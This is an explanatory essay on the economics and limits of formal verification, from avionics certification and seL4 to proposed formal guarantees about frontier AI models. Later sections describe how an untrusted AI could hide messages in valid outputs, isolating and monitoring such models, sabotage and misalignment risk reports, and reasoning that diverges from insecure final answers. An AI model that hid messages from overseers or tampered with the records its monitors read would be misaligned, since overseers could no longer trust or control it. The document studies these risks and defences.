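Even a partial specification takes work, and the organisation that pays for it often isn't the one that benefits. For example, a proof about a car's brakes mainly protects the people in and around the car, but the manufacturer pays for it. Each organisation involved can also get much of what it wants without a proof.

| | What it gains from proof | What it can use instead |
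|---|---|---|
| Researcher | Papers and benchmark results | Any other new result |
| Programme manager | A striking demonstration before the programme ends | A demonstration without proof |
| Contractor | Fewer tests to run and repeat, if the regulator agrees | The tests it already knows how to run |
| Regulator | Evidence about cases that nobody tested | Tests and reviews that its staff can judge |
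| Buyer | Fewer failures while it owns the system | Trials and service records |
| Insurer | Fewer claims | Crash and claims records |

Insurers probably have the least reason to ask for proof. They can set premiums from past losses, and the institute that American insurers fund judged Waymo's cars by their crashes. An insurer would need to know how much proofs reduce claims before it could offer a discount for one, and it could learn that only by comparing many verified and unverified systems in service.

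Buyers have more to gain because they may own a system for decades, but they have to be able to judge a proof. RATP could because it had its own laboratory. In *Toward Practical Deductive Verification*, Brugger, Denis and Müller (2025) analysed interviews with 29 people who work on program proofs. Fifteen described difficulty communicating with people outside the field. One said that you can either ask others to trust you or lay out all the issues.

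### Papers, demonstrations and the GAO study

Universities reward new results more than usable tools. For *The 2020 Expert Survey on Formal Methods*, Garavel, ter Beek and van de Pol (2020) invited 170 leading specialists to answer 30 questions, and 130 did. Two-thirds agreed that academics in the field put too little effort into usable and robust software, and 61% that they care too much about novelty. In 67 comments, the experts blamed a lack of academic credit or funding for developing such software. They were split on who should do it, with 38.5% saying universities should develop usable tools and 36.2% saying this should be left to industry.

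A programme manager at DARPA has a different problem, limited time, because managers generally stay four or five years and a programme typically lasts three to five. In *Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency* (2015), the US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, examined how DARPA's results transition to military users. The report covers 150 programmes completed in fiscal years 2010 to 2014, but GAO could not calculate a success rate because DARPA defined and assessed transitions inconsistently.

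GAO analysed a random sample of ten programmes and found four factors that helped a technology move beyond DARPA. The two most important were military or commercial demand and a link to a research area in which DARPA had a lasting interest. Both were usually apparent when a programme began, while the other two emerged later. Ten programmes are too few to show how much each factor matters, but the findings fit HACMS. DARPA's interest in formal methods has lasted, with almost continuous funding since 2012. Demand was much less clear, since the researchers studied transition only in the last phase and nobody had promised to buy the result.

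GAO also found that DARPA treated transition as a secondary priority. The agency left transition to programme managers, gave them little training, and did not regularly assess their plans. GAO recommended regular assessments, more training and wider sharing of technical data. The Defense Department rejected all three recommendations, arguing among other things that DARPA's director already discussed transition throughout each programme. The Capstone programme at least tests demand early, because the armed services share its costs.

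Even a technology that somebody wants can fail to reach deployment. Nextgov's *Watchdog* (2015) quotes GAO's explanation of the "valley of death", in which buyers want a more mature technology than research agencies are willing to fund. Verification tools are especially likely to get stuck in this gap, because making a tool easy to use and keeping its proofs up to date produces few new research results.

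### CSIRO and the seL4 team

In May 2021 CSIRO, Australia's national science agency, decided to stop funding Trustworthy Systems, the group behind seL4. iTnews' *Data61 dismantles research group behind seL4 secure OS* quotes a spokesperson who called the group's field "a mature area of technology" that now had good support elsewhere. CSIRO planned to move the staff to AI projects or let them go.

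CSIRO's chief executive, Larry Marshall, gave the Australian Senate a further reason in June. seL4 is open source, so anyone can use it for free, and Marshall found it hard to see how Australia could build an industry on it. Heiser, the group's founder, disputed this in a blog post, *There's more to it, Dr Marshall!* (microkerneldude, 2021). He wrote that the work had already produced several companies and that the Australian Army used secure communication devices based on the group's technology every day. The electric-car makers Li Auto and NIO had also said they were building software for self-driving cars on seL4.

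Heiser had an obvious interest in the outcome, but the army's devices are a good example of verified software in routine use. They are not evidence against Marshall's point about who benefits. Australian taxpayers had paid for much of a proof that protects American helicopters and Chinese cars, and a national agency may reasonably prefer research whose benefits stay at home. But every other user can reason the same way and wait for someone else to pay for the proof's upkeep.

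The core team shrank from 38 people in January 2020 to 26 a year later and 22 in January 2022 (Heiser, 2022, *The seL4 Foundation*). Most of the fall therefore came before CSIRO announced its decision. The University of New South Wales funded the group for six months (iTnews, *UNSW gives dumped Data61 seL4 research group funding lifeline*), and in June 2022 Britain's National Cyber Security Centre agreed to fund its research, according to Trustworthy Systems. Heiser called the episode a "near-death experience" for seL4. It survived partly because the group had set up a foundation in 2020 to keep the kernel from depending on one organisation. By 2022 Heiser considered the number of qualified people the main challenge.

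### How a proof earns certification credit

Contractors in aviation have a clear financial reason to use proof. DO-178C, the standard for software on civil aircraft, expects engineers to write requirements, break them down into detailed requirements for each part, and write code that implements these. They must be able to trace the code back to the requirements and show that the compiled program meets them. Most of this evidence traditionally comes from tests.

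The 1992 version of the standard mentioned formal methods only briefly, as a possible alternative. DO-178C has a supplement on them, DO-333, which sets out when a proof can replace a test and what other evidence must accompany it. The regulator then gives the contractor certification credit, which means it accepts the proof as meeting an objective that would otherwise have been met by testing.

Suppose a detailed requirement is that a function must never command the rudder to move more than 20 degrees. To test this, engineers run the function on typical and extreme inputs and check each output. They may have to repeat the tests whenever the function changes. To prove it, they write the limit as a formula and use a tool to show that the code stays within the limit for every input. But the proof is usually about the source code, and the aircraft runs the compiled program, so engineers still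 have to show that compilation has not changed the behaviour and test the software on the aircraft's computer.

Engineers also use tests to find code that no requirement called for, by recording which parts of the code the tests run. A proof doesn't run the code, so DO-333 adds four objectives for contractors who replace these tests with proofs. Military Embedded Systems reports that Airbus and Dassault Aviation have shown that a combination of proofs and reviews can meet the objectives.

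Airbus began introducing formal techniques before the supplement existed. In a 2004 presentation, it said that new verification tools must be usable by ordinary avionics developers, bring early benefits and fit easily into existing work. For a critical program on the A380 airliner, the company replaced tests of individual units of code with proofs. This changed only the design phase and the unit checks, according to *Formal Verification Workbench for Airbus Avionics Software* (Duprat, Favre-Felix and Souyris, 2006). *Formalise to automate* later reported that Airbus had been introducing formal techniques for over a decade and considered them ready for large-scale use.

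Proof can save a lot of money because checking avionics software is expensive. Moy and Ledinot's *Testing or Formal Verification* puts the cost of verification at up to seven times that of all other development. At that ratio, avoiding a tenth of the verification work would save the equivalent of 70% of all other development costs. They report that proof was cost-effective at Airbus and Dassault, mainly because it saved time on checks that engineers had to repeat. Moy works for a company that sells verification tools and Ledinot works for Dassault, so they are not neutral. But an aircraft maker has little reason to keep paying for a method that loses money.

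The software these proofs cover is in service on airliners, which puts the proofs at the top of the ladder of outcomes. But they apply to individual pieces of conventional software and do not show that the aircraft as a whole will avoid a collision. Like the European railway standard, DO-178C permits proof but does not require it, so a contractor that finds testing cheaper can keep testing.

### Why learned weights don't fit

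Engineers can't trace a requirement to specific code in a neural network. An ACAS Xu network has about 13,000 parameters, and no engineer can point to the ones that implement "turn away from an intruder on the left". Recording which code the tests run doesn't help either, because what the network has learned is in its parameters, and a single input can run nearly all of the code that does its arithmetic.

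In a paper for a conference of aviation authorities in September, the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA, 2026) said that the behaviour of learned systems may be hard to describe fully by breaking down requirements, and that nobody can separate it from the training data and process. EASA therefore wants evidence about how developers chose and labelled the data, whether the network copes with new and slightly altered inputs, and how operators will monitor it. Tools like α,β-CROWN could supply some of the evidence about altered inputs, but EASA does not ask for formal proof in the paper.

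EASA's rules are still proposals. The agency published detailed specifications for trustworthy AI in November 2025, partly in response to the European Union's AI Act, and a proposed third issue of its guidance in June 2026. *EASA Opens First Artificial Intelligence Consultation* (Bailey, 2025) reported that a second set of proposals would follow in 2026, applying the specifications to particular areas of aviation. EASA's September paper does not mention this second set.

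The industry standard is late too. Since 2019 a joint committee of SAE International, an engineering association, and EUROCAE has been writing guidance on aircraft systems that use machine learning, to be called ARP6983 in the United States and ED-324 in Europe. In August 2025 the two organizations expected to publish it in June 2026 (SAE International and EUROCAE, 2025). EUROCAE's *WG-114* page now lists it as a draft due on 31 December 2026. Reports on use cases and on reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by trial and error, are due in June 2027. A manufacturer that wanted to use the networks would still have no finished standard to follow about six years after RTCA approved ACAS Xu with lookup tables.

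### What practitioners say

Garavel and colleagues asked their 130 experts what limits the use of formal methods in industry. Each could choose up to 12 answers from a long list, which included these:

| Limiting factor | Share who chose it |
|---|---|
| Engineers lack proper training | 71.5% |
| Academic tools have limitations and lack professional maintenance | 66.9% |
| Formal methods do not fit into industrial design processes | 66.9% |
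| Managers are not aware of formal methods | 57.7% |
| Formal methods do not fit into standard certification processes | 46.9% |
| Formal methods cost too much, with no immediate added value | 26.9% |
| Other approaches to software quality work better | 13.1% |

Only 2% of the experts thought formal methods never pay for themselves. While 58.5% expected a profit in the medium and long term, just 15% thought the methods pay off immediately. Airbus asked for early payback, and a contractor with one fixed-price contract may not be around to collect savings that arrive years later.

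A larger survey had similar results. Gleirscher and Marmsoler (2018), in *Formal Methods in Dependable Systems Engineering*, collected answers from 216 people, half of whom had used formal methods in practice as engineers or consultants. Respondents rated scaling up to large systems as the toughest obstacle, followed by skills and education. Regulators were only a minor reason for using formal methods, which Gleirscher and Marmsoler link to standards not requiring them even at the highest safety levels. Many respondents intended to use formal methods more in industry, though they may not follow through.

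The interviews by Brugger and colleagues focus on proofs about programs. Nineteen of the 29 interviewees said such proofs take a lot of expertise, and ten cited poor returns as a barrier, one of them calling verification "ridiculously expensive". Most thought it worthwhile mainly for critical software. Twelve brought up the work of maintaining proofs, whereas Gleirscher and Marmsoler's respondents rated maintenance as the least difficult obstacle listed. This may be because the survey also covered more automatic methods, such as model checking, where engineers can often rerun the tool.

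All three studies mostly heard from people who already knew formal methods. Seventeen of Brugger and colleagues' 30 interviewees develop verification tools. Such people know what makes proofs difficult, but they are a poor source on why managers who have never commissioned a proof decided against it. They may also find it easier to blame engineers' training than to doubt the value of their own field.

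Trained people are still hard to hire. Half of the experts thought universities pay too little attention to formal methods, and Garavel and colleagues reported that courses were shrinking at many universities while companies moved their specialists to AI. These answers all predate the AI-written proof of the xv6 kernel, and AI has probably made the shortage of proof writers matter less since then. But one of Brugger and colleagues' interviewees said the bottleneck was turning what people want into a specification. That still needs someone who understands both the product and the logic.

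### A Black Hawk without a proof

In March 2026 the US Army received a Black Hawk helicopter that can fly with or without a pilot. It came from DARPA's Aircrew Labor In-Cockpit Automation System (ALIAS) program, which began over ten years ago to build a removable automation kit for existing aircraft. Sikorsky, the helicopter's maker, developed the autonomy software, MATRIX. ALIAS gave the Army a new capability, whereas HACMS, which also put new software into a military helicopter, made the aircraft harder to hack.

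DARPA (2026) says ALIAS "tested and proved" the technology. "Proved" here refers to flights, as it does for the F-16's ground collision system. In 2022 a Black Hawk flew with nobody on board for the first time, and the software handled everything from pre-takeoff checks to landing, including simulated failures. Neither DARPA nor the Army mentions formal proof in announcing the handover, though Sikorsky's engineers may have used some in work the announcements don't describe.

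The helicopter is experimental, and the Army will use it as a "flying laboratory", although DARPA calls the delivery a transition. The U.S. Army's *US Army soars into future with delivery of first autonomous-ready Black Hawk* (2026) says test pilots and engineers would spend the following months checking how well people can control it from the ground and how it performs on realistic missions. An executive quoted in Lockheed Martin's *Sikorsky Completes Integration Of MATRIX Autonomy Suite* (2026) says the Army can now "mature and qualify" the autonomy, so qualification is still to come. ALIAS has therefore reached the same stage as the HACMS helicopter, demonstration, but its prospects look better because the Army has a use for the result in its programme to develop a kit for its hundreds of Black Hawks.

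ALIAS also shows that slow progress into service is not unique to verified systems. It had a major manufacturer and an interested buyer, and it ran more than twice as long as a typical DARPA programme, but it still ended with one test aircraft. Some of the delay with HACMS is probably due to the normal pace of military aviation.

### Was testing good enough?

A simpler explanation for the rarity of proof is that buyers considered it and decided testing was good enough. The best evidence comes from airliners. Moy and Ledinot noted in 2013 that investigators had attributed no deaths to faulty implementation of aircraft software since 1992, when most of that software relied on tests and reviews. Even among the experts Garavel and colleagues surveyed, 38% thought it was definitely or probably possible to design trustworthy systems without formal methods, and several gave aircraft as an example.

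That safety record covers faults in implementing requirements, not faults in the requirements themselves. In 2018 and 2019, two Boeing 737 MAX airliners crashed, killing 346 people, after their software repeatedly pushed the nose down because of a faulty sensor reading. The software met its requirements, so a proof against those requirements would have succeeded too. The crashes are therefore an argument for examining requirements more carefully, which writing a formal specification can help with, rather than for replacing tests with the kind of proof that DO-333 allows.

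*Proposed Formal Methods Supplement for RTCA DO 178C* (2011), a set of slides, lists aviation experts' growing discomfort with the limits of testing and Airbus's good experience with proof among the likely reasons work on the supplement began in 2005. Airbus adopted proof to check increasingly complex software at a reasonable cost, not because its tested aircraft were crashing. Testing could be good enough for safety and still cost more than proof.

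Testing had not made the Little Bird, a working helicopter, secure against hackers: DARPA's red team broke into it in less than an hour. Tests of normal operation are weak evidence of security against an attacker who searches for an input nobody tried. But a military buyer may see no losses from such a weakness until a war, so it can go on believing that testing is enough.

The explanation also assumes that buyers made a comparison. RATP and Airbus did, and both chose proof, though Airbus chose it for only some of its software. RTCA's committee used simulation to compare ACAS Xu with a partly proved rival, and the proofs made no visible difference there. For most other buyers, there is no record of a decision either way, and more than half of the experts surveyed by Garavel and colleagues thought managers did not know that formal methods existed.

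## Formal guarantees about frontier AI

People who call for formal guarantees about frontier AI may mean guarantees about the model's own behaviour, a program or plan it produces, the software and hardware around it, or its effects on the world. Each guarantee needs a different specification and different assumptions, so success with one is weak evidence about the others.

| Target | Possible theorem | Main assumptions | Closest earlier case |
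|---|---|---|---|
| The model's own behaviour | For every prompt, the chance of a harmful reply is below one in a million | A formal test can identify harmful replies | TaxiNet, whose vision network had no formal specification |
| The model's outputs | This program never writes outside its own memory | The compiler and processor work as modelled | The AI-written compression program |
| The software and hardware around it | Code that the model runs can reach the internet only through one checked channel | The hardware works as modelled, and nobody gives the model another route | seL4 in the HACMS helicopter |
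| Effects on the world | The chance that the AI's actions kill anybody this year is below one in 10,000 | A model of everything the AI might affect, including people | Driverless cars |

Some AI outputs are nearly as hard to verify as effects on the world. Proving that a plan for running a power station is safe, for example, requires a model of the power station.

### Proofs about language models

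The most complete proofs concern tiny networks. In *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) trained 151 transformers, the type of network behind language models, to pick the largest of four whole numbers from 0 to 63. Each network has about 8,300 parameters. A computer can test all 16.8 million possible inputs, and the networks are right 99.9% of the time on average.

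Nobody can try every input to a real language model, so the researchers looked for shorter proofs based on how the networks work. They learned this by studying the networks' parameters, an approach called mechanistic interpretability. Each network gives every input number a weight that grows about 3.4-fold each time the number increases by 1, then copies the number with the most weight. For example, if the inputs are 50, 49, 20 and 7, the network gives 50 about 77% of the weight and 49 nearly all the rest.

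Gross and colleagues proved that a network must be right about an input if it is right about certain simpler inputs, which contain at most three different numbers. This proof guaranteed an accuracy of 95% and took about four million times less computation than checking every input. They also wrote proofs whose length grows more slowly as the problem gets larger, which big models would need. The best of these guaranteed an accuracy of 70%, and some guaranteed only 28%.

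The guarantees were weaker than the networks' true accuracy because some small effects inside the networks had no known explanation. A proof has to assume that these errors combine in the worst possible way, although in practice they mostly cancel. In a network with many layers, the worst case soon becomes useless. Suppose each layer can double the error it receives and adds 0.001 of its own. After n layers the error could be as large as

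0.001 × (2ⁿ − 1),

which is about 1 after ten layers and over a million after 30. Gross and colleagues suspect that there is often no short explanation for why errors stay small in real networks. They suggest settling for guarantees about typical errors, but these would be less useful against an attacker who looks for the worst case.

Later work on larger models has met the same problem. *Interactions between crosscoder features* (2026) describes a way to generate such proofs automatically and applies it to a 33-million-parameter model that writes simple stories. The bounds were informative within single layers but not for the whole model, and the researchers call the procedure "not yet practically applicable to large models".

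In *Certified Mechanistic Interpretability*, Zhang, Huang and colleagues (2026) tried to prove that a given part of GPT-2, a language model from 2019, keeps focusing on the same word when the numbers representing the input change slightly. In a version with 355 million parameters, they certified this in 41% of cases, while a search for counterexamples suggested that it could be true in up to 91%. The changes allowed were typically only 3–7% of the distance between a word and its nearest neighbor, so the certificates do not extend to any different sentence. For the deeper layers, they also estimated an error term by sampling instead of proving a limit on it.

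Researchers can prove theorems about much larger models if each theorem covers only one prompt. A language model gives each possible next token a probability, so the probability of a whole reply is the product of the probabilities of its tokens. *BEAVER* (Wadhwa, Suresh and colleagues, 2025) uses this to explore the possible replies, starting with the most likely. Suppose a model replies "no" with probability 70%, "yes" with probability 20%, and something else the rest of the time. If a checking program accepts "no" and rejects "yes", the probability of an acceptable reply must be between 70% and 80%. Checking the other replies narrows this range.

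Wadhwa and colleagues tested five open models with 4 billion to 70 billion parameters, adding instructions designed to make them misbehave. They called a prompt safe if the chance of an acceptable reply was at least 90%, and risky if it was lower. Of 300 prompts meant to produce toxic text, they proved at least 262 risky and at most one safe for each of three models. The smallest model did best, with 142 prompts proved safe and 54 proved risky. An earlier method, described in *Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models* (Nazeri, Schmuck and colleagues, 2026), adds up the probabilities of the harmful replies it finds, so it can prove a model unsafe but never safe.

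| Work | Parameters | What the theorem covers | How tight it is |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gross and colleagues | 8,300 | Accuracy over all 16.8 million inputs | 95% proved, 99.9% true |
| *Interactions between crosscoder features* | 33 million | Errors in explaining the model | No useful bound for the whole model |
| Zhang, Huang and colleagues | 355 million | One part's focus, under tiny changes to an input | Certified in 41% of cases, possibly true in 91% |
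| Wadhwa and colleagues | 4–70 billion | Short replies to one prompt | 6–54% of prompts undecided, depending on model and task |

Frontier developers seldom publish the size of their models, but Kimi K2, an open Chinese model from 2025, has about a trillion parameters. That is 14 times as many as the largest model in the table and 120 million times as many as each of the networks that pick the largest number. The difference is greater than the table suggests, because the theorems cover less as the models grow, from every input for the smallest networks to a single prompt for the largest in the table.

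The replies in the tests by Wadhwa and colleagues were also at most 32 tokens long. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, there are 10¹⁶⁰ possible replies of that length, and a frontier model may write thousands of tokens before it finishes a task. The search can ignore most unlikely replies, but it still needs more computation as replies get longer. The definition of harm is another weakness. For toxic text, harm was defined by a score from another neural network, so "safe" means only that the reply would probably get an acceptable score from that network.

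Most of the small filters used to screen a model's replies are language models too, so they are also hard to verify. *Beyond Red-Teaming* (2026) gives exact guarantees for the last layer of such a filter, but reports that bounds carried through the earlier layers become too loose to be informative. A survey, *Evaluating and Improving the Robustness of Large Language Models* (2026), finds that most defences for language models still have no provable guarantees. It predicts that verifying individual properties of models with billions of parameters will become feasible. There is not yet a theorem about how a frontier model behaves across the prompts people might give it.

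### Outputs and surroundings

Verifying an output avoids the size problem, because a checker can examine a program without analyzing the network that wrote it. AI systems can now often supply the proof as well. The specification remains a problem, and gaps in it are more dangerous when the AI is untrusted, because an AI with aims of its own could deliberately exploit a gap that a human programmer might exploit by accident.

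An output that meets its specification can also carry a hidden message. If 1,024 factory schedules would pass the check, the AI can convey ten bits of information by choosing among them. Nora Ammann, who now directs ARIA's programme, suggests in *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* also requiring the AI to prove that its solution is the only one. The AI could then only give that answer or decline, which conveys at most one bit. This would work for some mathematical problems, but a software specification usually has many correct programs. For those cases, Ammann proposes limiting how much information the choice can carry.

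HACMS is a close precedent for proofs about the software around a model. The red team could run any code inside one partition of the helicopter's computer but could not get out, and a company would want the same isolation on a computer running an untrusted AI. The same limits would apply. seL4's proofs do not cover timing channels, and no isolation proof restricts what an AI does through the channels that people deliberately give it. Companies increasingly let AI agents send messages, run programs and spend money, just as the HACMS team let an authorised operator give any order.

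### The case for provably safe AI

The most ambitious proposal covers all four targets. In *Provably safe systems*, Tegmark and Omohundro (2023) argue that people can keep control of artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that matches people at most tasks, only by requiring mathematical proof at every level. Chips would run only programs that came with a proof that they met agreed safety rules. AI would discover useful methods and write them up as ordinary programs with proofs attached. Companies would mostly deploy these programs instead of neural networks, whose inner workings the two consider too messy to verify.

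One of their examples is a terrorist group that uses AI to design a virus, hires a laboratory to make it, and spreads it with drones. Proofs could stop the attack at several points. The design software would not release a design without a proof that it was safe for people, the DNA synthesis machine would not make it, and the drones would not take off.

"Provably Safe Systems: The Only Path to Controllable AGI" (Tegmark and Omohundro, 2023) bases the claim in its title on Gödel's completeness theorem, which states that anything true in every case the axioms allow has a proof. Computers have finitely many states, so if there is no proof that a computer is safe, there must be some way to make it unsafe, and a sufficiently capable AI may find it. This reasoning is correct for a mathematical model of a computer, but it shows only that a safe design has a proof, not that anyone can find it. A company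 may therefore build a safe system without being able to prove that it is safe. Even a system with a proof may be unsafe if the real hardware differs from the model.

Replacing neural networks with programs is the least tested part of the plan. Tegmark and Omohundro argue that networks are powerful because they can learn, so once a network has learned a method, an ordinary program should carry it out equally well. In the talk *Provably Safe AI*, Tegmark describes software that examined a network trained to add numbers and wrote a Python program that did the same thing. The researchers then proved in Dafny that the program adds any two numbers correctly. But people already knew how to program addition. Nobody has a comparable program for holding a conversation, or even a definition of what it should do. Tegmark and Omohundro acknowledge that converting a network's knowledge into code may require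 AGI, which some researchers think would be too late.

They compare their proposed rules to drug regulation, and Tegmark has argued that AGI without quantitative safety bounds should be illegal, as it is illegal to sell a drug without them. But drug companies get their figures from clinical trials, not mathematical proofs, so the analogy is a better argument for evidence like Waymo's crash statistics than for proofs.

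Tegmark and Omohundro were right in 2023 that AI could not yet verify software automatically but probably soon would. AI agents have since verified a whole operating-system kernel.

### Objections and replies

Ammann's article answers several critics, mainly Andrew Dickson and Zac Hatfield-Dodds. It defends the guaranteed safe AI approach that Dalrymple and colleagues proposed, which is less ambitious than Tegmark and Omohundro's plan because it accepts a limit on the probability of harm.

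Dickson's main objection is that a proof covers a model of the world, not the world. His example is the Perseverance rover, which landed on Mars in 2021. Its engineers had a formal guarantee that the onboard computer would run as designed, but not that the rover would land safely. Ammann agrees that every model is imperfect but replies that a model can be conservative instead of exact. A model that only places a temperature below 50 degrees can still be correct, and that may be enough for a proof.

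The railway cases support this reply. The proof about the driverless train requires only a minimum braking rate, which a metro operator can establish. On the road, however, cautious assumptions soon make the result useless. A robotaxi that must allow for the car in front stopping instantly has to stay 168 metres behind it. The grid result also becomes useless if the model assumes that every driver could unplug at once. Ammann's reply therefore works where somebody can set narrow limits on what the surroundings may do. She accepts much of this, since she recommends the approach for fields with a solid scientific understanding and not for problems that depend on what individual people do.

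Dickson also argues, less convincingly, that a proof would need complete data about the state of the world at the start. The proof for the train covers every starting position and speed from which the train can still stop, so the controller needs only enough data to confirm that the train is within that range.

A commenter on *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* calls it "risible" to claim that useful models of this cautious kind are feasible. The commenter also argues, mistakenly, that monitoring a system would be pointless if there really were a guarantee. A guarantee depends on its assumptions, and monitoring can check whether they still hold. In DARPA's Assured Autonomy programme, for example, HRL's monitor measured how far the vehicle had departed from the model used in the proof.

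Another common objection is that nobody can specify what counts as harm. Ammann replies that engineers can forbid certain states without defining everything that people value. They may not need to prove that the AI is safe, only that a backup controller can still take over in time, as in run-time assurance. But this works only if the backup can undo the danger. A train can brake, but nobody can take back instructions for making a weapon once a chatbot has given them to a user. Ammann concedes that the approach is not promising for chatbots, which are one of the main ways people use frontier models, because language is too open-ended to specify.

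The sharpest disagreement is about biology. Dickson does not expect anyone to build a DNA synthesis machine that is provably unable to make something harmful. Ammann argues that it would be enough to refuse to make a virus's DNA if a check shows that any of its proteins could help it enter a human cell, without predicting exactly how the virus would affect the body. This rule would also block some useful gene therapies, so she suggests allowing sequences for which an antibody is available.

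In the talk *Formal Verification is Overrated*, Hatfield-Dodds says this would take something like a thousand years of progress in microbiology. AI may shorten that, but none of the earlier cases involved anything close to such a model, and Ammann accepts that the whole scheme is currently too hard. The simpler rule would also miss bacteria that carry a toxin gene and could poison people without entering their cells, so a machine could satisfy the specification and still make something deadly. IronFleet's specification had the same kind of omission, because it did not require the server to ignore repeated requests.

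Dickson also asks how anyone could know that the machine in front of them is the one described in the proof. Ammann proposes using cryptography and tamper-resistant hardware to confirm which software a machine is running. That answers part of the question, but people must then trust the hardware. A chip can have a manufacturing fault or a hidden circuit that the proof about its design does not cover, as people learned from the dispute over VIPER.

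Finally, the critics doubt that AI will help soon enough. AI already helps with proofs. Ammann also expected it to help experts write models and specifications, and it now does so for software. There is much less evidence that it can produce reliable models of physical systems, which Dickson considers the harder part.

The two sides agree most about verified software. Ammann thinks it could let defenders stop having to continually find and fix security flaws. Hatfield-Dodds also supports building verified tools, but says they are no substitute for work on the safety of AI itself. HACMS and seL4 support both views. Their proofs made computers much harder to attack, but did not establish that any pilot, human or artificial, would fly well.

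### How companies justify releasing models

Companies use tests and written arguments to justify releasing frontier models. They test what a model can do, such as help make a weapon, and how it behaves in staged situations. Some then publish a risk report, which resembles Waymo's safety case.

Anthropic published its first sabotage risk report as a trial in October 2025. *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025) concluded that there was a "very low, but not fully negligible" risk of the company's models acting on their own in ways that contributed substantially to a later catastrophe. Anthropic published two reviews with it, one by its own staff and one by METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models.

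METR has since reviewed more of Anthropic's reports, using material that the public cannot see. In March 2026, METR (2026) examined an unredacted report on the risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4.6. Anthropic sent a revised version during the review, and METR expected the public report to change accordingly. Anthropic later argued in another report that the risk of a catastrophe from the model automating research was very low. In its *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report*, METR concluded: "We do not think the report adequately supports its conclusion." METR (2026) again expected Anthropic to revise the public version. Outside reviewers can therefore get a company to change its argument, but they cannot stop it from releasing a model.

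*Making sense of the misalignment risk model* lists the three main subjects of Anthropic's 186-page August 2026 report: misalignment (a model pursuing aims its developers did not intend), the automation of research, and chemical and biological weapons. Anthropic raised its rating of the risk from misalignment from "very low" to "low", but noted that the evidence could still plausibly support the earlier rating.

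Anthropic's earlier argument about automated research covered only Claude Opus 4.6 and less capable models, so a more capable model needs a new argument. Waymo's evidence gets stronger as its cars drive further, because injury crashes are common enough to count. AI companies have no equivalent count for catastrophes, and even one could be unacceptable. Mobileye's objection to relying on statistics is therefore stronger for frontier AI than for robotaxis.

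A proof about misalignment would be valuable, but no theorem exists that could replace Anthropic's judgement. Proof could still support parts of a risk report. For example, a company could prove that a model cannot alter the records its monitors read, if the hardware works and no employee gives the model access. People would still have to judge whether the monitors recognise bad behaviour in those records.

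Wadhwa and colleagues found a reason for caution about the common practice of checking a model's written reasoning. They tested two models that write out their reasoning before they answer. When the code drafted in the reasoning was secure, the final answer still had more than a 10% chance of being insecure in 22% of cases for one model and 49% for the other.

### Does anyone require proof?

No known law or company commitment requires a formal proof about a frontier model. The newest American commitments come from an AI safety accord that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX signed with President Trump on 29 September 2026. On 3 December, they agreed on its first deadlines. Faisal (2026) reports in *Trump's AI Task Force Gives Six Tech Giants Until Dec 31* that by the end of the year each company must set up an internal team to monitor the safety of its models and hire an outside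 auditor to do the same. The companies face no penalty if they miss the date, and Political Wire's *Trump AI Task Force Sets First Safety Control Deadlines* (2026) quotes a description of the accord as "nonbinding".

The details that might matter for proof are due later. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026) reports January dates for control standards and board reviews. According to CFi.CN's *特朗普AI任务组设年底大限 六巨头须聘外部审计师* (2026), the companies will also publish, by the end of December, a plan for technical controls on cybersecurity and biological risks. That plan could include verified software, but none of these reports mentions it.

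The auditors will need to be able to judge the evidence, a problem RATP solved by building its own laboratory. METR could identify what was missing from Anthropic's argument because it had access to unpublished material and staff who understood it. An auditor who received a formal proof would also need to examine its specification and assumptions. AI auditors have no equivalent of aviation's DO-333 to guide these decisions, so a company that proved something about the software around its model could not know in advance what credit auditors would give it.
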